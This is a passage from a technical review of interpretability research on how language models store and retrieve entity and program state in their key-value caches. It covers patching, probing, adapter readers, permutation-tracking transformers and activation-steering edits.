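| `b`, which the operation reads | 2.39 → 1.14 | 2.37 → 0.99 |
| An uninvolved variable | 3.05 → 2.50 | 2.96 → 2.80 |
| Another uninvolved variable | 3.06 → 2.54 | 3.17 → 2.81 |

After 768 or more training steps on the uninvolved variables, the readers were still close to chance accuracy. So the operation line doesn't seem to give access to the whole program state.

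Wu and Shomali worked out this pattern on `a = b` and predicted it for `a = b + 1` before running the test, but the statistical comparison they had specified in advance found no effect. That comparison required the reader to match the donor on several variables at once, including one that the operation line gives no information about. Afterwards, they chose the comparison they report. They also excluded one of three readers because it performed too poorly with nothing hidden, though its results were in the same direction. The losses in the table still make the pattern fairly convincing, but the test was less strict than "predicted in advance" suggests.

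### Separating the address from the value

Suppose a recipient program sets a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, then runs `a = b + 1`, so the correct value of `a` is 19. The donor program starts with the same values but runs `a = c + 1`, which gives 21. Wu and Shomali copied the keys and values of the donor's operation line into the recipient and left every line visible.

Untrained Llama-3.1-8B then answered 21 in 64.2% of cases, compared with 0.8% without the patch. The operation line could have supplied either the number 21 or an instruction to look at `c`. To find out which, Wu and Shomali hid the line `c = 20`. The model then never answered 21, so it had been reading 20 from that line and adding one. The patched entries therefore contained an address, which fits Oh and Demberg's finding that a swap redirects the model to an object's original mention.

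To test for the value itself, they hid all four assignments and used a donor with b = 22 that also runs `a = b + 1`, so the number 23 could come only from the operation line. The three trained readers output 23 in 47% to 51% of cases, and the untrained model did in 12%. The trained readers did nearly as well when the donor took the 22 from `c`, so they don't depend on which variable supplied the value. With no patch, or with a donor in which every value was different, the readers output 23 in at most 5% of cases.

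Untrained Llama, then, reads the address but hardly ever the value, and isolation training lets it read the value too without weakening its use of the address. The contrast is smaller in Mistral-7B, which follows the address about as often as Llama but already gives the donor's value in 19% of cases without training, and in only 30–33% with it.

The trained readers also seem to use the stored value as an address to find a visible line with the same number. In another test, every line was visible, the recipient had `b = 18` and `c = 22`, and the donor had `b = 22`. Both programs ran `a = b + 1`, so an address based on the variable's name would still lead to 18. The trained readers answered 23 in 30% to 51% of cases, but much less often when Wu and Shomali hid `c = 22`.

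Wu and Shomali say that the untrained model also uses the operation line "by value", but their results support this only weakly. The untrained model answered 23 in just 2.5% of cases in that test. In another experiment, they changed one property of the address at a time. Moving the variable's name redirected 41 percentage points of the untrained model's answers, moving its position in the text redirected 32, and moving its value redirected 13. So the untrained model's address seems to consist mainly of the variable's name and position.

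With swaps, the untrained model behaved as the address account predicts. When all lines were visible and the donor had different values, it applied the swap to the recipient's values in 82% of cases and returned the donor's value in 1.3%. The trained readers returned the donor's value in 44% to 48% of cases, but in those texts the value also appeared on another of the recipient's lines, so they could have read it there. When one reader was tested on a related task, removing that overlap lowered the rate from 42% to 11%.

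### One token in the middle layers

Both the address and the value are mostly at a single token, the operand's name (the "b" in `a = b + 1`). In the trained Llama readers, patching this token alone transferred the donor's value as often as patching the whole line, and patching all the other tokens together transferred nothing.

The next table compares where the untrained model finds the address with where the trained readers find the value. *Patching* copies in the donor's entries for the whole operation line, and its figures show how much more often the answer followed the donor. *Overwriting* replaces the entries at the operand's name with ones from a program where that name has no value, and its figures show the change in correct answers.

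| Layers (of 32) | Address, patching | Address, overwriting | Value, patching | Value, overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.00 | 0.00 to −0.02 | 0.00 | about 0.00 |
| 8–11 | 0.00 | 0.00 to −0.02 | +0.04 to +0.12 | −0.13 to −0.23 |
| 12–15 | +0.95 | −0.75 | +0.21 to +0.33 | −0.18 to −0.20 |
| 16–19 | about 0.00 | about 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.06 to +0.03 |

Layers 12 to 15 matter for both the value and the address, and Wu and Shomali conclude that the trained readers get the value from the same record that the untrained model uses as an address. The overlap is clear but incomplete, because overwriting layers 8 to 11 harmed retrieval of the value about as much as overwriting layers 12 to 15 but had no effect on the address. In Mistral-7B, both are mainly in layers 14 to 17.

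At "b", the model hasn't yet read "+ 1", so the cache entries there can't contain the result of the addition. Wu and Shomali confirmed that these entries contain the operand by patching the same token and asking about `b` instead of `a`. The readers returned the donor's value of `b`. When the question is about `a`, the reader must therefore add the 1 itself. Overwriting the token "a", the variable that changes, made no difference.

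So in this example, the line that uses `b` records the value of `b` rather than the new state of `a`, which a reader can work out from that value. The same could be true of the swap. The tokens for each box might contain its *old* item, and the reader would have to exchange them. Wu and Shomali didn't locate the items within the swap line, so we can't tell whether it contains the new arrangement or only what is needed to work it out.

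Their test on ToMi, a set of short stories about people moving objects, also recovers an earlier state. In the visible line, Jack moves the apple to the green box, and the question is where the apple was at the beginning. Isolation training raised accuracy from 4% to 97–100%, so the line that describes the move carries the apple's previous location.

### Does the adapter look up the answer or compute it?

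We can be confident that the cache contained information about the hidden lines before training. The form of that information is less clear, because the reader is a whole language model with up to 13.6 million trainable weights added. Like a nonlinear probe, it could compute the answer from pieces of information that the writer never combined. It must do this for the addition in `a = b + 1`, for example.

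Wu and Shomali also trained only part of the adapter on the swap programs. With only the query and key matrices trainable, two readers reached 71% and 80%, about the same as with all four matrices (71% and 82%). Training only the value and output matrices gave 70% and 34%. Training the query and key matrices can change which positions the reader attends to, but the base model's weights still determine what it takes from them. This makes a lookup plausible, but Wu and Shomali point out that it doesn't rule out new computation, because changing attention at one layer also changes what every later layer receives.

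The readers also depend heavily on their training data. Those trained on values from 10 to 25 scored between 3% and 17% on values from 30 to 45. To find the cause, Wu and Shomali varied the answer separately from the other values in the program. In two readers, accuracy stayed at 71% and 86% when only the other values were outside the training range, but fell to 4% and 5% when only the answer was. The pattern was weaker in a third reader. The readers seem to have learned to recognise particular numbers, much as a probe learns a fixed set of labels, rather than a general lookup, which should have worked for any number.

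After training on values from 10 to 99, readers scored 36% to 47% on values from 30 to 45, but at most 2.5% on values from 200 to 299. In another test, a reader trained on three box operations answered "nothing" in all 256 cases of a fourth operation. These failures show the limits of the readers but don't establish whether the cache contained the answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning controls for the amount of practice but not for the reader's power, since that adapter was never trained to answer from the operation line alone. Wu and Shomali acknowledge that they have no capacity-matched control and didn't vary the adapter's size. One such control would be to train an equally large adapter on a line where we don't expect a record. They also added a filler line after the swap, and their readers recovered almost nothing from it (5.5%), but those readers were trained on the swap line. Training a reader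 on the filler line from the start would be a fairer test of what that line contains.

When all the lines were visible again, isolation-trained readers were 2 to 17 percentage points less accurate on new programs, so training the adapter also changed how they process ordinary text.

### When an untrained model does read the value

Other studies have found untrained models that do take content from later cache entries. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) gave models texts containing the line "register S is online" and a later line stating that register M mirrors S. After the model had processed both lines, they removed the first line's cache entries and asked about M. The remaining text does not specify whether M is online.

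In Qwen3-8B, changing the removed state changed the answer in 131 of 256 pairs of texts. The new answer matched the removed state 130 times and never contradicted it. But this worked only when there were two possible states:

| Removed information | Model's accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One of two states | 93.4% | 50% |
| One of four | 22.3% | 25% |
| One of eight | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| A three-digit number | 0% | below 1% |

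Linear probes on the cached values recovered the four-way and eight-way states almost perfectly in matched texts, so the values contained the information even though the model couldn't output it. This may explain the small logit shifts that Wu and Shomali saw. A weak signal can determine whether "online" or "offline" is more probable, but it may not be enough to make the right item more probable than every other word.

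Accuracy also depended on the wording of the later line. In Qwen3-8B, it was 94% when the line said an alert flag "was made consistent with" a check result, but 52% when it said the flag "was written from" the result. To test whether the wording changes what the model stores, Cai and Cai gave two sources opposite states and had the later line name one of them at random. A linear probe can succeed at that line only if the model has already worked out the named source's state. In four models, probes on the cached values were right at least 99% of the time for all sixteen wordings tested. So the wording affected what the models read back much more than what they stored.

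Their probes could also recover a removed state from an unrelated line later in the same text, which complicates Wu and Shomali's claim about uninvolved variables. If that holds in Llama too, a program's operation line could carry information about variables it doesn't mention, in a form that the adapter failed to learn.

Multiple-choice questions give a clearer example. Wu and Shomali tested Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and hid the question after the model had processed it. Accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 59.9%. When the model had processed a question from another subject instead, accuracy was 29.9%. The question comes before the options, so the model can start to evaluate each option while processing it, and the later tokens then carry information directly useful for the answer.

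Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, reports a similar result for rules. In one example, a customer may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", and the status then changes to "shipped". Updating only the keys and values at the status left the model's decision unchanged. Recomputing the keys and values of all later tokens gave the correct new decision. This alone doesn't show which of those tokens matter, since they may include the request itself. But copying the eight most influential positions recovered 74% to 79% of the change, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random positions.

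Li also tested whether the later tokens contain a conclusion or just a copy of the status. Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, which reverses the correct decision. Copying the later tokens' cache entries from the changed text reversed the model's decision almost completely, so those tokens contain the result of applying the rule. When the model could reason in text before deciding, updating the status alone was enough to change its decision, because the model went back and read it.

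In these cases the model can compute something useful before it reaches the answer, and the result is often a choice between two options. In the box task, by contrast, the swap line doesn't reveal which box the question will name, and the answer is one of many possible items. Both differences could make a model more likely to go back to the original mention, but no experiment has varied them separately.

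### The apparent conflict with linear probes

Tang and colleagues found that linear probes couldn't recover a box's contents at the phrase that changes them. This seems to contradict Wu and Shomali's result, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Tang and colleagues | Wu and Shomali |
|---|---|---|
| Models | CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B |
| Operations | Put, remove and move, up to twelve in a text | One swap or assignment |
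| What the decoder must recover | Everything in the box | One item or number |
| What it reads | The last layer's vector at the box number | The keys and values of the whole line, at every layer |
| Decoder | 100 separate linear probes | The model with a trained adapter |

The choice of layer may be enough to explain the different results, because the record that Wu and Shomali found in Llama-3.1-8B is in layers 8 to 15 of 32, well below the last layer. The probes' linearity is a less likely cause, since Cai and Cai's probes on cached values, also linear, worked almost perfectly, though on simpler states.

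The type of operation may matter just as much. The model can add an item after reading "Put the watch into Box 1" without looking up what is already there. If a line mostly carries the information its operation uses, this line would not need to carry information about the peach that was already in Box 1. A swap doesn't name any items, so the model needs the contents of both boxes to work out its effect. If this explanation is right, both results would be correct even if the researchers had used the same model and layers.

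The two groups' results also can't be compared directly on any one model. Wu and Shomali trained readers on assignments only for models that could already do them, so they didn't train one for the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B, which got just 15% of the `a = b + 1` programs right. In another format, where that model scored 87%, overwriting the operand's name lowered its accuracy by 76 percentage points, so it seems to store an address at that token. But Tang and colleagues studied the version without instruction tuning, which Wu and Shomali didn't test for an address or a value.

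The decoder's design can also change the result on a single cache. Zhou and colleagues tried to detect from keys and values whether a later record replaces an earlier one. For Qwen3.8-27B, a fixed measure of the distance between values scored 0.409, no better than chance (0.5). A trained classifier scored 0.862 when the model had processed the two records together, but 0.514 when it had processed them separately. Here too, the useful information was in the keys and values the model computed while it could see the earlier record.

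We could settle much of the disagreement by training linear probes on the middle-layer keys and values of Wu and Shomali's swap lines. If the probes recovered the new contents of each box, the choice of layer or operation would explain Tang and colleagues' result. If they recovered only the old contents, the adapter must be computing the swap.

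## Models trained to track state, where later steps do use it

The box experiments test whether a model reads a stored state when it answers a question. They don't show whether a model can apply an operation to the state left by the previous one. The clearest evidence for that comes from models trained to track state.

### Composing swaps

The texts that Li, Guo and Andreas used contain only rearrangements. Each input token stands for one way to reorder three or five objects, and after every token the model has to predict the order the objects are now in. With the three boxes of the running example, a sequence of four swaps looks like this:

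| Operation | Contents of R, S and T afterwards | Swaps so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit, sock, toy | even |
| Swap R and S | sock, rabbit, toy | odd |
| Swap S and T | sock, toy, rabbit | even |
| Swap R and S | toy, sock, rabbit | odd |
| Swap S and T | toy, rabbit, sock | even |

Most of the experiments start from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model with 12 layers, and fine-tune it on sequences of 100 rearrangements. With a for a rearrangement and s for the state after it, the loss adds up the errors at every position:

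L = − Σₜ log p(sₜ | a₀ … aₜ).

The state-tracking model is trained with a target state for every token, whereas a pretrained model only has to predict the next word in a text about boxes.

These models have only about a dozen layers but can handle sequences of around 100 operations. They don't need a layer for each operation because they can combine rearrangements before applying them to the contents. In the table, the first two swaps together move the contents of R to T, S to R and T to S, and the last two swaps do the same. Applying this combined move twice to the starting order gives toy, rabbit, sock, as in the last row.

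Some of the models seem to use an *associative scan*, which relies on this grouping. With h(t, ℓ) for the combined rearrangement that position t holds after layer ℓ,

h(t, ℓ) = h(t − 2^(ℓ−1), ℓ − 1) · h(t, ℓ − 1).

Each layer joins neighbouring groups of operations in pairs, so the groups double in size with each layer, and seven layers are enough for 128 operations.

Other models seem to begin with a shortcut, computing the *parity* of the whole sequence of rearrangements. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which is the same however the swaps are chosen. A model can find the parity of the whole sequence in a few layers because it only has to count the odd rearrangements. With three objects, knowing the parity narrows the six possible orders to three, and a scan then determines which of the three is correct.

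### How probes and patches tell the mechanisms apart

Li and colleagues predicted what linear probes and prefix patching would show for these two mechanisms and for two simpler ones. To patch, they take two sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement, run the model on the altered one, and replace the activations over a prefix with those from the original. The model gives the original answer if the restored prefix includes the information about the first rearrangement that later layers use.

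| Mechanism | Probe for the state | Probe for its parity | Shortest prefix that restores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation per layer | Improves steadily with depth | Improves steadily or stays low | Grows by one token per layer |
| All operations at once | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | The same | Jumps from the first token to the whole sequence |
| Associative scan | Covers twice as many operations with each layer | Follows the state probe or stays low | Doubles with each layer |
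| Parity, then a scan | As for the scan | Perfect after a few layers | Doubles if the parity is unchanged, otherwise jumps to the whole sequence |

The trained models showed only the last two patterns. Training runs that differed only in data order could produce different mechanisms, but within each model the probing and patching results always matched.

To test the parity mechanism, Li and colleagues separated the pairs in which the altered rearrangement changes the parity of the final state from those in which it doesn't. When the parity stayed the same, the necessary prefix grew in the same way in both kinds of model. When it changed, the parity models gave answers with the wrong parity if only part of the sequence was restored above roughly layers 3 to 5, because the parity at the final position already reflected the altered rearrangement. Early layers of the parity models also contain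 attention heads that attend almost only to odd rearrangements, which the scan models lack.

In several of the scan models, a linear probe could recover the final state, but no linear probe at any layer could recover its parity. The state determines the parity, so the information was present, but not in a form that a linear probe for parity could decode. This is a real case of what the invented example of two multiplied directions illustrated, that a probe can fail even when the information is there.

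Both kinds of model became much less accurate beyond a certain sequence length, which was generally longer for the scan models. Li and colleagues treat the predicted patterns as necessary signs of each mechanism, not as proof, and expect the models' internal details to be more complicated.

### Which earlier positions hold results that the model reads

Consider eight operations, numbered 0 to 7, in a model that follows the scan exactly. The final position reads one earlier position in each layer:

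| Layer | Position it reads | What that position holds at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Operation 6 |
| 2 | 5 | The combined effect of operations 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 3 | The combined effect of operations 0 to 3 |

Position 3 holds a state, because it covers every operation from the start. The final position combines that state with the effect of operations 4 to 7, so a later step does compute from an earlier state. Position 5 holds only a partial result when the final position reads it. The full state after operation 5 forms there one layer later, and the final position never uses it, though position 13 of a longer sequence would.

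Even in a model that outputs the state at every token, a probe could therefore find a correct state at position 5 or 6 that the model doesn't use for its answer at position 7. Whether the model uses the state depends on how far away the later token is, much as the use of a trait depended on the question in Bogdan and Lindsey's result.

The real models roughly match the arrangement in the table. When Li and colleagues set the vector at one position to zero, almost every position mattered in the early layers. In higher layers, the positions that mattered were spaced further and further apart, and near the top no single earlier position mattered. The strongest attention links form a tree that reaches further back with each layer. Some links cross or duplicate each other, possibly because several trees overlap.

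Prefix patching can test whether later steps use the intermediate state, which patching at the readout position can't. The model computes the prefix vectors before it reaches the later rearrangements, so they can't contain the finished answer. If restoring them brings back the right final state, the model must have combined them with the later rearrangements. The test doesn't show which prefix positions matter, but the result from zeroing single positions suggests that, in the higher layers, the model reads a few combined results.

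### Editing a state while the text stays the same

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) directly tested whether a later operation acts on an edited value. They fine-tuned the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write the state after each one before giving the final state.

Each of the eight states has a *visible* part with four values and a *hidden* part with two, and the model writes one letter for each state. A tally of the moves determines the visible part, but the hidden part also depends on their order. It is called hidden for this reason, not because the text leaves it out. The researchers used two sets of rules, Q8 and D8, named after mathematical groups. Making the move T twice restores the starting state under D8, but under Q8 it restores only the visible part and flips the hidden part.

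Let s = (v, h) be the current state and s̃ = (v, 1 − h) the same state with its hidden part flipped. At the letter for the hidden part, in layer 12, Shih and colleagues changed the activation z to

z̃ = z + Π( μ(s̃) − μ(s) ),

where μ is the average activation for a state and Π projects onto 16 of the 3,584 dimensions. They had estimated these 16 directions from other texts, using the differences between the averages for the two hidden values. The letter in the text stays the same, so the printed state and the edited activation now disagree.

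If m is the next move and ĥ the hidden part that the model then predicts, *register agreement* is

R = P( ĥ = h(m·s̃) ),

the probability that the prediction is correct for the edited state. *Counterfactual Update Selectivity* subtracts the probability that it is correct for the original one:

CUS = P( ĥ = h(m·s̃) ) − P( ĥ = h(m·s) ).

Register agreement was 0.80 under Q8 and 0.91 under D8. It was only about 0.02 after editing 16 random directions, or directions perpendicular to the chosen ones, so the model nearly always continued from the printed state after those edits. Replacing the whole vector with the average for the flipped state had no greater effect than editing the 16 chosen directions. Because the hidden part has only two values, agreement nearly determines selectivity. If the model always writes one of the two letters, CUS is 2R − 1, or about 0.6 and 0.8 here.

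The same edit worked in Mistral-7B after the same kind of training, with an agreement of 0.93 and 0.94.

### Did the edit supply a state or an answer?

An edit could produce these numbers without changing the state that the model computes from. It might simply make one letter more likely at the next step. To test for this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the move from m to m′, using only cases in which the two moves lead to different hidden parts. The *move-swap* selectivity is

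T = P( ĥ = h(m·s̃) ) − P( ĥ = h(m′·s̃) ).

A push towards one letter would be right for one move and wrong for the other, so T would be around zero. T was 0.57 under Q8 and 0.68 under D8.

The edit might also carry over a next state that the model had already worked out. The prompt lists all the moves before the model starts to write, so the activation at a state's letter could contain the following state as well as the current one. In the *conflicting-continuation* test, the researchers therefore copied in an activation from another text in which the flipped state really occurred but a different move came next. That text's own next hidden part, h(src), conflicts with the one that the current move should produce, and the measure is

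L = P( ĥ = h(m·s̃) ) − P( ĥ = h(src) ).

The model followed the current move in 80% of cases under Q8 and copied the other text's continuation in 20%, so L was 0.595. Under D8, the shares were 90% and 10%, and L was 0.805.

These controls make the result much stronger evidence than a changed answer alone. A patch that turns "sock" into "cup" may only have made "cup" more likely everywhere, but here a single edit has to produce different letters for different moves.

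Under both Q8 and D8, flipping the hidden part before a move always flips it after the move. Applying the move to the edited value therefore gives the same result as computing the ordinary next value and then flipping it, so neither control can distinguish the two. Swaps between boxes would be a stricter test. If we edit the contents of Box R, the next swap determines which box's answer should change, and the other boxes' answers should stay the same.

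Shih and colleagues also looked at how the next step reads the state. Under Q8, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22, from the edited letter to the position that predicts the next hidden part, removed 94% of the selectivity. Under D8, the strongest single connection accounted for only 24%, but blocking four together removed about 69%. The stored value is compact in both cases, since the edit reached its full effect with one direction under Q8 and two under D8. Under D8, editing the leading direction alone failed because the model didn't use that direction. An experimenter who erased or replaced only that direction could have concluded that the model ignores the state.

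In the main tests, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the point of the edit. When the model wrote these states itself, one-step agreement stayed at 0.90 under D8 but dropped to 0.66 under Q8, below the researchers' preset threshold of 0.70. The final answer followed the edited state in 85% of cases under D8 and 72% under Q8. These percentages are weak evidence of how long the edited activation itself matters, because the model writes the changed state one step after the edit and can read it from the text after that.

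### What the comparison with ordinary steering adds

The same paper also tests whether ordinary steering changes a state. It uses *Function Vectors*, which average the outputs of a few influential attention heads over texts that demonstrate a task. Adding such a vector to the Q8 model's activations produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases, not far below the 80% from the register edit. But the two edits changed the activations quite differently. The change from steering was about 2.2 times as large, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions.

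Shih and colleagues report the move-swap and conflicting-continuation controls only for the register edit. They acknowledge that the steering vector might still lead later layers to the same state by another route.

They examined steering more closely on two word tasks, in models without the state-tracking training. Each prompt gives ten examples, such as English words with Spanish translations, but the answers are shuffled among the examples. The researchers tried to restore the right answer by editing the activations at the prompt's last token. The table gives each edit's effect as a fraction of the effect of copying in activations from an unshuffled prompt at all the remaining layers.

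| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the unshuffled prompt, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector scaled down to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |

At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It worked without recreating the activation that the model has when it does the task normally.

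The one-layer patch may have failed because later layers still receive information from the shuffled examples and undo the patch, as can happen with a patch at the full stop after a swap. The researchers chose both settings because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common this is. For entity state, the comparison is mainly a reason not to rely on strong edits. If a large vector added at an update token changes the model's answer from "sock" to "cup", this is weak evidence that the model had stored "sock" there.

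### Why these models differ from pretrained ones

With boxes described in ordinary language, Oh and Demberg found that models retrieve the object from its original mention once the question arrives, and Tang and colleagues' probes for earlier states showed no sequence of states across layers. The likely explanations for why the trained permutation models behave differently are that they had intermediate states as training targets, that some of them write the state out as a token, and that the box texts name the objects. Pretraining alone can't explain the difference, because most of the permutation models had the same kind of pretraining before they learned to combine operations.

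Shih and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of using intermediate states as training targets. They trained a second model on the same moves and final answers but left the intermediate states out of its targets. Editing the state's letter had no systematic effect in this model. In Mistral-7B, register agreement was 0.51 under Q8 and 0.44 under D8, compared with 0.50 and 0.54 for the pretrained model without fine-tuning.

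A model that applied the rule correctly but was unaffected by the edit would score near zero, because it would continue from the printed state. A score near 0.5 means the model was guessing the next hidden part. Probes on the Qwen models are consistent with guessing for Q8. They recovered the next hidden part with only 54% accuracy in the pretrained model and 52% in the model trained on final answers, compared with 97% in the model trained on every state. For D8, accuracy was about 75% in the first two models, so some information about the next state was decodable even though the edit didn't redirect that state.

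The comparison therefore shows that training on the written states makes the model use them. It doesn't rule out an internal state in the model trained on final answers, which had never learned to continue a written list of states and could keep a state somewhere else when it answers in its own format.

This comparison can't separate the effect of writing the state as a token from the effect of using the state as a training target, because the two occur together. The permutation models show that writing the state isn't necessary. They predict a state at every position, but their input contains only the rearrangements, so they never read a state back as text.

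Writing out each state helps with longer sequences. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of moves among 60 states. One version wrote each state before predicting the next. The others had the same training targets and also predicted the state after every move, but they didn't read their earlier predictions. Only the transformer that wrote its states stayed close to perfect as the sequences grew longer. It needs to apply only one move at a time to the last state it wrote, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of moves.

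This model also seems to use the states it writes. Zhang and colleagues trained it on sequences that each used moves from only one part of the full set, and it still succeeded on sequences that mixed moves from different parts. A method that relied only on familiar patterns in the moves would probably have failed. They also patched individual components and found that the important ones were the first feedforward block at the current move and the late feedforward blocks at the last written state. They didn't edit a written state while keeping the next move fixed, so their evidence that the model computes from that state is less direct than that of Shih and colleagues.

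Tang and colleagues suspect that a model may have little need to keep its own record when it can copy object names from the text. They also cite research suggesting that pretraining doesn't encourage models to learn information the current task doesn't need. They didn't test either idea by changing the texts or the training.

Oh and Demberg's swap sentences name only boxes, yet the models still went back to the description. If the names matter, they may only need to appear somewhere in the text.

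Wu and Shomali partly test that version. Their adapters learned to read the stored item reliably only when the descriptions were hidden during training, so adapters seem to have no need to learn to read the stored copy when the original is visible. But the model that writes the cache stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show whether naming the objects in the text also makes a model less likely to store an updated state. Testing that would require training whole models on the same swaps and targets, with the objects named in one set of texts and not in the other.
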